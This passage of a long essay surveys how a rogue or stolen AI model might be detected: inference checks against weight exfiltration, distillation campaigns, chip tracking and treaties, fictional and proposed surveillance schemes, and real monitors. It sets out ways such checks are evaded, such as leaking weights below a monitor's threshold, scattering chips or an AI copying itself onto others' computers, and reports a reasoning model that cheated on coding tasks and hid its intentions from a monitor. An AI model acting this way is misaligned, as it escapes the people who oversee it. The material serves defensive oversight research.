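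Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed a way to catch this. A separate, trusted computer runs the same prompt through the same model with the same seed, which should produce the same tokens as the server if nobody has interfered. Rounding differences between chips can still change the result when two tokens are almost equally likely, so the method estimates how likely each of the server's tokens was, allowing for that noise, and treats very unlikely ones as suspicious.

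On one open-weight model with 30 billion weights, this cut the amount of information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what it had been. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then, open-weight models may have closed much of the gap with the stolen model, making it much less valuable, though not worthless.

Rinberg and colleagues point out that the check detects tampering with the server, but not a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour. If an untampered model somehow wrote its weights into its answers, the trusted computer would produce the same answers and find nothing wrong. So the check is more useful against a human thief, or an AI that has taken over the server's software, than against an AI that can act only through its answers.

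False alarms are a more immediate problem. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one innocent mismatch in 41% to 87% of complete answers, depending on the model. They also turned the earlier method into a simple alarm that went off at the first token classed as dangerous. This alarm went off for nearly every honest server and entirely missed the simpler of their two simulated attacks.

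They built a monitor that gathers weak evidence over many answers instead. It starts with a score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a kind that rounding rarely causes, and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch. The monitor sets λ, which determines how strongly it reacts, using only earlier answers. With an honest server, the multiplier averages no more than 1, so the score does not tend to grow, and the chance that it will ever reach 200 is at most 1 in 200. The researchers allow another 1 in 200 for the possibility that they set q too low, which keeps the risk of any false alarm to 1%, however long the monitor runs. The full version averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch.

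The guarantee holds only while conditions stay the same. If customers begin asking very different questions, or engineers change the software, someone has to measure q again.

In simulations, the monitor caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed did better, and on one model the monitor failed to catch them within 250 answers even when they hid about 0.03 bits in each token. A terabyte of text a day is about 250 billion tokens, so a thief who controlled all of it could leak nearly a gigabyte a day at that rate and would need about three years to steal a one-terabyte model.

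That rate is probably slow enough to protect weights, but it doesn't protect algorithmic secrets, because a kilobyte would fit into a few hundred long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that checking can limit this channel but cannot close it, since a server has to send answers to be useful.

### Smaller models and copied answers

All these delays depend on the weights being large, and the weights may not stay large. Dean expects leading models to grow to ten terabytes by April 2027, then shrink to five by December as AI researchers find more efficient designs. A thief also may not need the whole file. If much of a model's value comes from the later stages of training, someone who already has a good open-weight model might need only the part those stages added. *Text compression can help secure model weights* describes, as one example, a team that uses a public model with a private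 add-on of 10 to 200 megabytes. The team's ordinary traffic is about 0.7 gigabytes a day, so a thief could send out the add-on in twenty minutes to several hours without exceeding that rate.

Distillation avoids the problem of moving large weight files, because the copier needs only the model's answers, which any customer can buy. A limit on outgoing data cannot prevent this without also preventing sales.

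In early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic made a similar accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

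The campaigns generated little traffic. If each answer were four kilobytes, or about 700 words, all 16 million would total 64 gigabytes, a small fraction of the text that OpenAI is thought to send out in a single day. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for accounts that behaved alike, comparing internet addresses, details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same groups on their own services. A careful copier who needs only a thousand examples would leave much less evidence to compare.

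Banning the accounts achieved little by itself. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. It also mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. The copiers reacted quickly to new products, too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

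Anthropic has also missed less visible misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. Their access lasted several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it in April 2026 only because of a tip from outside the company. It then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, so an alarm for large transfers would not have caught them.

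### After the alarm

An alarm can stop a theft only if someone acts on it before the transfer finishes. In *AI 2027* the transfer is over within two hours, so telling the White House that morning rather than a month later would do little to stop the theft. If outgoing data were capped at one gigabyte a day, even after a month a thief would have only 30 gigabytes of a two-terabyte model, or 1.5% of the weights, far too little to run it.

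Once a thief has the whole file, the company can still cancel the stolen credentials, look for the insider and make a second theft harder, but it cannot recall the file. Getting one copy back would not undo the theft, because the company still has the original and the thief may have made other copies by then. *Text compression can help secure model weights* says that defenders are unlikely to steal the weights back. The thief still needs enough suitable chips to run the model, so defenders have to look for those instead.

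## Monitoring and controlling computer chips

Chips are much easier to track than model weights because each one is a physical object with a serial number, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. In Vernor Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006), a government has put controls inside every legal device, which is about as far as chip control can go.

### The Secure Hardware Environment

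The novel takes place in San Diego in about 2025. People wear computers in their clothes and see the network through contact lenses, and American law requires these devices to run the Secure Hardware Environment (SHE). Under the SHE, a device can do almost nothing without digital certificates, signed statements that vouch for whoever presents them. Both flying an airliner and moving data between two parts of one processor require an exchange of certificates.

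Vinge described the hardware in a 2006 talk. According to a Guardian report quoted by Boing Boing, the SHE reserves some bandwidth and a small portion of every semiconductor for regulators. Manufacturers build it into new chips, so it spreads as people throw away their old ones. Police, soldiers, tax collectors and copyright owners all have their own reasons for wanting it, so no conspiracy is needed.

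The Department of Homeland Security has the most power over the system. When US Marines take over a university's network late in the book, they assert the department's authority in a few seconds and then control the cars, wearable computers, medical devices and financial systems there. Spies also use the SHE. Alfred Vaz, a senior Indian intelligence officer, uses it to keep the people in an operation from learning who is directing them.

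Many people evade the controls on chips. A Homeland Security briefing mentions rising illegal imports of computers into Los Angeles and Orange counties. The department watches about 300,000 people in the American southwest who tinker with hardware, and finds it more productive to track most of them than to arrest them. Vaz brings a swarm of small robots with no compliant chips. Tommie Parker, a retired computer scientist, gives his friends computers that run an outlawed operating system. The computers need the legal network to reach the outside world, so the plotters use a bridging device that wraps the illegal traffic in valid licences.

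### Revoking Rabbit's certificates

Vaz and two colleagues, Günberk Braun of European intelligence and Keiko Mitsuri of Japan's, have hired an agent to get them into San Diego's biology laboratories. The agent, Rabbit, appears as a cartoon rabbit and proves far more capable than they wanted. Braun and Mitsuri suspect that Rabbit is an AI, and Vinge never settles the matter. They don't know where it is, either. When they first met Rabbit, European analysts could say only that whoever was behind the image was probably in North America.

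Braun's team still finds a way to attack Rabbit. Each certificate in a chain is valid only if the authority above it is, and the team discovers that all of Rabbit's certificates depend on one authority, Credit Suisse. When Rabbit breaks into the spies' own network, Braun has Credit Suisse revoke everything it has vouched for.

Trains and aircraft across Europe stop safely. In San Diego, robots lose the signals that tell them where they are, and one falls on a woman and crushes her leg. The university library, which relies on motors to keep its balance, starts to topple until the Marines intervene. Homeland Security also loses contact with 5% of its threat analysts, although their work should not have depended on a Swiss bank's certificates. The department later learns that some of its own planning had been serving Rabbit's ends, and that Rabbit had compromised the SHE, which MIT Technology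 Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* calls "unhackable". The Americans might never have discovered this if Braun had not had the certificates revoked.

Rabbit keeps running for a few minutes by falling back on other certificate authorities and having programs file legal appeals against the revocations. It then fades away with a faint "help". Two months later, a librarian to whom Rabbit had promised a medical cure has received one and suspects that Rabbit is lying low.

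The method is clever because nobody has to find the machine. But it depends on tracing Rabbit's certificates through what Vinge describes as billions of unknown paths. The novel, which is otherwise careful about sensors, presents this crucial step as a triumph without explaining how Braun's people did it.

The nearest real event is the fall of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011. Hackers broke in and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on internet users in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting the company's certificates. This also affected Dutch government websites that relied on them, so Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give officials time to replace them. The hackers' own computers kept working, because a web certificate shows who runs a website and doesn't control access to a processor. Revoking one would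 therefore barely hinder an AI on its own hardware. Rabbit is vulnerable only because the SHE makes every processor depend on certificates.

### Two imagined treaties

Recent proposals focus on the chips in data centres rather than those in everyone's clothes. In the more hopeful of the two endings to *AI 2027*, the United States and China agree in 2028 to limit AI. They have already counted their chips and stationed inspectors, and they start replacing the chips in their data centres with tamper-evident ones that have the treaty's rules built in.

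Replacing the chips takes time, and until that is well advanced the treaty depends on the inventory. The scenario gives little detail on how either country knows that the other's list is complete. AIs also do much of the negotiating, and the Chinese one secretly betrays its own government. If such an AI helped design the new chips, the inspectors would need to understand the design well enough to spot a deliberate flaw.

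The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people, has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations used, counted in FLOP. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. The coalition of member countries would have to approve and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and training above 10²⁴ would be illegal.

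To make these limits enforceable, countries would register their chips and move any large group of them into monitored facilities, where inspectors could verify what the chips were doing. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, the leading supplier, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites, and inspectors could visit suspicious ones. (The draft also deals with countries that refuse, ultimately by force.)

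The cold store in the earlier example would break this rule. If each of its twelve servers held eight H100s, the group would have 96, six times the limit. Inspectors wouldn't have to prove that the model was stolen, because having the chips there would itself be an offence.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the chips' custodians first report figures on their use to a national regulator and to an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Later, the hardware would also report directly to the international agency, making it harder for a dishonest custodian to alter the figures.

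### How to find out where a chip is and what it is doing

Under a chip registry, the manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, and every later owner would have to report a sale, as with cars. An inspector could then compare the registry with the chips in a data centre. This would show which chips were missing, but not where they had gone.

Signal delay can help show where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key installed at the factory, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Delaying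 the reply can only make the chip seem further away. The most likely way to cheat is to extract the key and leave it in a small computer in Singapore while the chip goes elsewhere, so the key has to be very hard to extract.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind, which a smuggler would not install. If checks were compulsory, a smuggler could still disconnect the chip. The authorities would then know that something was wrong, but not where to look.

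The signed reply is an example of attestation, a cryptographic statement by a chip about where it is or what it is running. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already attest that they are genuine and that nobody has altered their built-in software, but this doesn't show which model somebody is training. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would collect the records from a random sample of chips and ask the owner for a training history that accounts for them. They could then repeat parts of the training to check that the history was true.

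Inspectors can check a small sample of chips because a large training run uses so many. Suppose a country secretly uses 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips for a forbidden run. An inspector who picks 300 registered chips at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one of those 1,000. If a rogue AI were running on just two of the registered chips, the chance of picking at least one would be about 0.6%.

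Unregistered chips still need electricity and cooling. The cold store used about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 10,000 chips would draw 12.5 megawatts, as much as a small town. Satellites can detect new substations and rows of cooling fans, and thermal cameras can show whether equipment is running. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center flew a thermal camera over a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The footage showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, though the company had applied for a permit for only 15. But the campaigners already knew where to look. The same chips would be harder to spot in an old aluminium works that already had power lines.

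Someone can rent chips without having a building to house them, but cloud companies can check customers' identities and sources of payment. They can also learn a lot about how the chips are being used from their activity, without reading any data. In training, many chips work at full load for weeks and exchange huge amounts of data with each other, but send little outside. Chips used to answer questions are in constant contact with users, and their load rises and falls through the day. If a customer claimed to be running a shopping website but its servers behaved as they would in a training run, the provider could ask for an explanation.

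### What American law requires

The main proposal for location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they are exported, starting within 180 days of the act becoming law. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had moved somewhere unauthorized or that someone had tampered with it. As of 3 December 2026, Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. The Chip Security Act covers exports, so it would not help find a secret cluster in Nevada.

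Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a US licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to chips in overseas data centres.

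The rule gives data-centre operators a strong reason to find out who their customers are, which would also help in a search for a rogue AI. But the rule is meant to slow Chinese companies, and a criminal who rents two chips under a false name wouldn't count as a significant user. Account names are also weak evidence of identity, as shown by the reseller that kept 20,000 fraudulent accounts open with Anthropic.

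### How long a hidden cluster would need

An H100 can in theory perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% of the maximum is a reasonable result, or about 4 × 10¹⁴. The time a cluster needs, in seconds, is therefore

training threshold ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

The table applies this to the draft treaty's two thresholds and to 10²⁶, the level that defines a frontier model in California's AI safety law. The costs use the draft's price for 16 chips, and the power figures use the cold store's 1.25 kilowatts per chip.

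| Hidden H100s | Cost of chips | Power | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 20 kW | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.25 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 12.5 MW | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9½ months |

The limit of 16 chips works well for the upper threshold. Reaching that threshold with 16 chips would take five years, and few groups would wait that long for a model that would be far out of date when they finished, although lower-precision arithmetic could roughly halve the time. The limit does not stop groups from crossing the lower threshold, which 16 chips could do in under three weeks.

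Inspectors would have about a month from the start of training before a site with 1,000 chips reached the forbidden level. With 10,000 chips they would have three days, which is hardly enough to arrange a visit, so they would have to find the site while its owners were still buying chips and connecting the power. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on 1,000 chips would give inspectors more than nine months.

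### Untracked chips, better methods and scattered sites

Companies have already sold millions of AI chips that nobody tracks. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many chips would be enough for fourteen of the largest clusters in the table. China also makes its own AI chips, and American law cannot require those to have location checks.

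Defenders can reply that the problem shrinks as chips age, since old chips fail and use too much electricity for the work they do. Vinge relied on the same process to spread the SHE. Under a proposal called offline licensing, a new chip would also do only a fixed amount of work before stopping until it received a new signed licence. A missing chip would eventually become useless even if nobody found it. But this would cover only chips made after the system starts, and the ones already in use could last for years.

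Better training methods are a harder problem. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take an eighth as much two years later, and 16 chips could train it in about seven and a half months instead of five years. The draft agreement acknowledges that models trained at its upper limit will become more capable over time, perhaps much more, and it restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. *Keep the Future Human* would let the international agency lower the computing limit as methods improved.

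Lowering the limit works for a while, but it soon affects ordinary equipment. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips is equal to about 18 H100s, so it would already be over the draft's limit. If the limit were cut to an eighth, a university laboratory with three H100s would need to move them into a monitored facility.

A group could also scatter its chips. In late 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 14 servers spread over three continents. Each server had eight H100s, half the number that the draft would allow in one place. The whole run still took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times what the draft would allow without approval. The method works, though a secret group would find it harder than Prime Intellect, which trained its model openly.

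Hiding 10,000 chips at 16 per site would take 625 sites. Each site needs a lease, an electricity supply and somebody to repair it, and anyone involved might talk. The sites would also have to exchange weights. For a model with 50 billion weights at two bytes each, every site would send about 100 gigabytes at each exchange, though compression can reduce this a great deal. An internet provider might notice hundreds of small offices sending large files at the same time. Scattering the chips therefore removes a clue that satellites can see but creates several that police and network engineers can see, and it probably makes the largest secret projects impractical. A project with 1,000 chips would need only 63 sites, which a determined group could manage.

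None of this would stop a group that starts with an open-weight model. Suppose it retrains a model of 32 billion weights on 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each, going through them five times. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the total is about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the draft's lower threshold. A single H100 could finish in seven hours.

### Privacy and control of one's own computer

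A chip that reports to the authorities, or stops when they withdraw permission, no longer fully belongs to its buyer. Rob Slade's review of *Rainbows End* in the RISKS Digest (2014) joked that because Homeland Security makes everyone use the SHE, it must be "SHE-who-must-be-obeyed". The novel takes the complaint seriously. Xiu Xiang, an engineer who helped design the SHE's hardware layer, needs to get up a hillside where her friends are in trouble. Her hired car won't turn onto the track because the only legal turn is the other way, so she ends up drilling through the dashboard.

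The security objection is at least as strong. Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a remote shutdown feature would help hackers and hostile governments. Rabbit's takeover of the SHE is a fictional example of what they fear, since a single flaw in a universal control system gives an intruder access to everything. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged backdoor risks of a chip it sold there. If such suspicions drive foreign customers to other suppliers, the United States will know less about where the world's AI chips are.

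Supporters can answer that a location check is far more modest than the SHE. It applies to expensive data-centre chips and shows roughly how far away a chip is, without revealing its owner's data. That seems a reasonable requirement for a $30,000 part subject to export controls. Offline licensing is harder to defend, because a hospital could lose its computers through a lapsed licence or a political dispute. The promise to leave personal computers alone will be difficult to keep if training methods go on improving, since a desktop computer may one day be enough to train a dangerous model.

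### Which rogue AIs these controls would reach

Chip controls work best against a very capable model that someone is secretly building from scratch, because defenders may find the project through sales records, power lines or employees who talk.

Chip limits are weaker against stolen models. The draft treaty allows anyone to own a cluster of sixteen H100s, which has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model like those in the exfiltration studies. The limit would still restrict how many copies a thief could run at once, which would help if the danger comes from large numbers of AIs working together.

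Chip monitoring would hardly detect an AI that copies itself onto other people's computers. The chips the AI uses have lawful owners and have not moved, so they would pass every location check. They would also pass attestation of their built-in software unless the AI had altered that software.

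## Surveillance by a more intelligent AI

An enforcer looking for an AI that has copied itself onto other people's chips would have to check what those chips were doing. No police force could read the activity records of every computer in the world, so many writers give the job to an AI more intelligent than any person. The leading examples are the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which see almost everything at home, much less elsewhere, and surprisingly little of what other Minds are planning.

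### What the Minds can see

The Culture is a society of about 30 trillion people, many of whom live on giant ships and artificial worlds. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Banks, Iain M*, the AIs called Minds that govern these places are essentially indistinguishable from them, so a Mind has sensors wherever its citizens live. Norman's *The Culture of 'The Culture'* describes this as total surveillance. The Minds can view every part of the Culture's habitats at any time, and can rescue people from danger almost instantly. They also have enough attention to use what they see. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Mind that runs one artificial world deals with its residents through millions of humanlike bodies, and could in theory talk to every resident at once.

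The novels therefore explain how some detections happen. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the hero, Gurgeh, tells an outsider that the Culture has very little crime and that it is hard to get away with anything "when everybody had a terminal", a device citizens use to talk to Minds. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, includes this passage. If someone does commit murder, the Culture sends a "slap-drone", a small robot that follows the murderer for life to prevent another killing.

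The Minds could learn more by reading people's thoughts, and they have the technology, but they treat its use as forbidden. Norman quotes Banks as saying that only one ship has ever done it. That ship, the *Grey Area*, appears in *Excession* (1996), where other Minds despise it. The taboo makes plots harder to detect, because people think of them before doing anything that reveals them.

Norman also points out that the Minds' powers rarely reach beyond the Culture's own environments. Otherwise, they could easily end any conflict in the series. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first of the novels, the fugitive is itself a Mind, hiding in tunnels on a dead planet. A mercenary hunts it with a sensor that detects concentrated mass. The Mind hides in the reactor car of an old train, where the reactor would explain a high reading. In a busy data centre, a stolen model's electricity use would have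 a similarly innocent explanation.

### The swarm and the fleet

In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay on the series, Banks (1994) considers machines that build copies of themselves and would eventually turn the whole universe into more copies. He thinks any intelligent AI would find this boring. Outbreaks still happen, probably by accident, but he expects them to be "unlikely to last long" against "beings possessed of a more rounded wit". He doesn't explain how those beings find out about an outbreak. To stop one early, they would have to notice it while it is small and harder to detect than a swarm that has consumed a planet.

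In *Surface Detail* (2010), specialists do this work. Allbery (2026), in a review of the novel, describes Restoria as the division that deals with "hegemonizing swarms", Banks's term for runaway replicators. A Restoria team is fighting an outbreak among millions of ancient factories orbiting a planet. The team needs no special powers of detection in this part of the story, because it already knows where the outbreak is and destroys the machines as they come out.

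Meanwhile, conspirators are using factories in the same ring to build a fleet of warships. They plan to destroy the computers that run virtual hells, in which several civilisations torture the recorded minds of the dead, and let the Culture take the blame. The Culture has people there with a good reason to watch the factories, yet work on the ships is well advanced before it finds out. Restoria is looking for machines that escape and multiply, and a factory quietly building a ship doesn't fit that pattern. A monitor that looks only for AIs copying themselves would likewise miss a stolen model that stayed on one server.

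A review in Strange Horizons complains that the novel's happy ending comes from an alien race readers have never heard of, "all-knowing, all-powerful parent figures" who resemble a deus ex machina. The reviewer objects to the plotting, but the aliens are also enforcers whose omniscience is unexplained.

### Minds that conspire unseen

The plot of *Excession* depends on Minds failing to watch one another. A mysterious black sphere appears, and the Affront, a species known for its cruelty, want to exploit it. A group of Minds thinks the Culture has a moral duty to curb the Affront, so it manipulates them into stealing some of the Culture's stored warships, which gives the Culture an excuse for war.

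Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, notes that Minds also hide the discovery of entire civilisations from one another. They can do so because each Mind controls what others learn about its thoughts and private messages. A few Minds become suspicious of their colleagues, compare notes and infer the theft from odd behaviour, but too late to prevent it.

The *Sleeper Service*, a huge ship that has apparently left the Culture to pursue its own interests, has secretly built 80,000 warships inside its hull. Another ship, with its own extremely intelligent Mind, has been following it but doesn't know about the warships because it can see only the outside of the hull.

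### The nanny and the gatekeeper

*Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (Goertzel, 2012) presents building a superior AI as a policy worth considering. The "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems, online and in the physical world, and control a large force of robots. Its built-in goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its mission. It would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and it would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

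Goertzel is more precise about the goals the Nanny should have than about what it would look for. He describes the source of its evidence only in general terms, as "worldwide surveillance systems". That might mean street cameras, internet traffic or the activity records of every data centre, and each would expose different rogues. Cameras would be useful against a group moving servers into a cold store, but almost useless against an AI copying itself between data centres.

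In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) imagines a narrower version, a "gatekeeper" superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. It would use the least intrusive surveillance that worked. If it found researchers building a rival, it might first try to discourage or distract them, and then sabotage the project so subtly that they didn't notice. It could even use nanotechnology to erase their memories of their progress.

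The gatekeeper's possible responses are described in detail, but its surveillance is described only as "the least intrusive" that would do the job. Citizens would mainly want to know how intrusive that is. It might mean inspecting chip factories, or it might mean putting a microphone in every laboratory. Secret sabotage would also make the gatekeeper's mistakes hard to correct. If it mistook a medical research project for a rival and sabotaged it, the researcher would have no way of knowing why the project kept failing, and nobody to appeal to.

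The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, ran a worldbuilding contest in 2022. Entrants had to describe a hopeful 2045 in which AI as capable as people had existed for at least five years, and explain how it had stayed safe and controlled. In the winning entry, Mako Yass's *To Light*, a staged demonstration of what a dangerous AI could do helps persuade governments to cooperate. In *Peace Through Prophecy*, by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, better institutions, including prediction markets, help countries agree to slow AI development. Both entries focus much more on how the world reaches an agreement than on how anyone would catch a group that secretly broke it.

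### Bostrom's surveillance scheme

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) worries about inventions that would let a few people cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, but nobody knew in advance that they would be. If anyone could have made one by heating sand in a microwave oven, civilisation might not have survived. He argues that a world with weak policing and weak global governance would eventually encounter such an invention if technology kept advancing. One response would be to watch everybody closely enough to stop the first person who tried to use it.

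He describes how such a system, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", could work:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. People may take it off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software interprets them in real time, classifying the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects.
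3. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The stations are huge office complexes, staffed day and night.
4. The officer can question the wearer over an audio link, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Someone who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest.

The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide people's identities until an investigation requires them. Human supervisors and other software monitor the officers for abuse.

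Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of global economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks it might save money, because it would also prevent much ordinary crime.

The number of officers needed would depend heavily on how often the software raised an alarm. If it flagged each person once a year and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would total about 1.3 billion hours a year, which is full-time work for roughly 740,000 officers. Weekly flags would require more than 38 million officers.

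Bostrom's is the most fully specified of the schemes because it covers every step from sensor to arrest. A critic can dispute details, such as whether $140 is enough or whether a cautious bomb-maker would cover the tag while working. The scheme also doesn't need a superintelligence, because software sorts the recordings and people make the important decisions.

Against a rogue AI, though, it would work only when people were involved. The tags might detect a thief installing stolen weights on a server, if the software could tell this from ordinary maintenance, but they would record nothing if an AI copied itself from one unattended machine to another. A version designed for AI would need sensors on the computers, which would raise the same problems as controls built into chips.

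Bostrom argues that the danger from future inventions is a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but that other considerations could outweigh it. He doesn't recommend building the system, and he deliberately described it in Orwellian terms as a reminder that a government might use it for other purposes, such as crushing dissent, perhaps permanently. Even if its builders didn't intend this, they would be creating what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on.

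### Ten thousand false alarms

Any system that searches a large population for something very rare will mostly find innocent cases. Suppose a monitor examines 10 million workloads, meaning separate jobs running on computers, and that 10 of them are rogue AIs. The monitor catches 99% of the rogues and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent workloads. It will then raise roughly

- 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alarms
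- 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real, although the monitor is right about 99.9% of the workloads.

The monitor is still useful because it has reduced the search from 10 million workloads to 10,000. If an expert could check each one in an hour, six experts could finish in about a year. But a rogue AI that can copy itself in hours would have moved elsewhere long before then. If the monitor repeated its search every day and flagged a new set of innocent workloads each time, the checks would require about 2,000 experts. The enforcer could also shut down everything the monitor flagged, but this would cut off a thousand lawful users, possibly including hospitals, for every rogue.

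A second monitor with the same accuracy could reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 10, leaving roughly one false alarm for every true one. This works only if the monitors make their mistakes independently. If both read the same activity records, an unusual but innocent scientific calculation that set off one would probably set off the other. A second monitor that used different evidence, such as who was paying for the computer, would be better.

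### What greater intelligence can add

The rule for combining evidence shows how a more intelligent watcher could do better. Before looking at the records, the odds that a particular workload is rogue are about 1 to a million. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (how often rogues produce the evidence ÷ how often innocent workloads do)

An alarm from the monitor multiplies the odds that a workload is rogue by 990, to about 1 to 1,000, because it goes off for 99% of rogues and 0.1% of innocent workloads. Suppose the computer was also paid for with a stolen card, and that this is a hundred times more common among rogues. The odds rise to about 1 to 10. Another independent, equally strong clue would raise them to about 10 to 1, which might justify a warrant.

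A very intelligent AI could recognise clues that people would overlook and estimate more accurately how often each clue had an innocent cause. It could also compare far more records, which could be a big improvement because a human analyst may have the decisive facts in two databases and never connect them.

But if nobody recorded how the customer paid, there is nothing to multiply the odds by, so they don't change. Information theory has an exact form of this principle, called the data processing inequality. Processing a record cannot add information about what caused it. If a rogue AI and an ordinary web service produce identical electricity readings, even a superintelligence cannot use those readings alone to tell them apart.

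An intelligent AI investigator wouldn't be limited to the evidence it is given. It could invent a better sensor, ask for more records or persuade an accomplice to talk. This may be the most plausible way for a superior AI to catch a careful rogue. But these steps take time and may require permission from a court or a foreign government, so a story that relies on them has to include them.

### Monitors in use now

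In a test of existing models, extra evidence greatly helped a monitor that was less capable than the model it watched. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to watch a stronger model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught about 60% of cases of two common kinds of cheating when it could see only the model's actions, and about 95% when it could also read the model's written reasoning.

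The researchers also found that when they penalised the stronger model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model learned to hide its intentions and often continued to cheat. A better monitor might have caught some of these cases, but the model's reasoning would have given it less evidence.

Other monitors check conversations for dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on one of Anthropic's Claude models against attempts to get around its safeguards. The filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but the share of ordinary requests the model refused rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a newer version wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests.

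These figures are impressive, but a rate of 0.05% would still produce 5,000 false alarms among 10 million workloads. Wrongly raiding a data centre is also much more serious than wrongly refusing a chatbot request. The test results came from known types of attack, and nobody has a large collection of real rogue AIs on which to measure a 99% detection rate.

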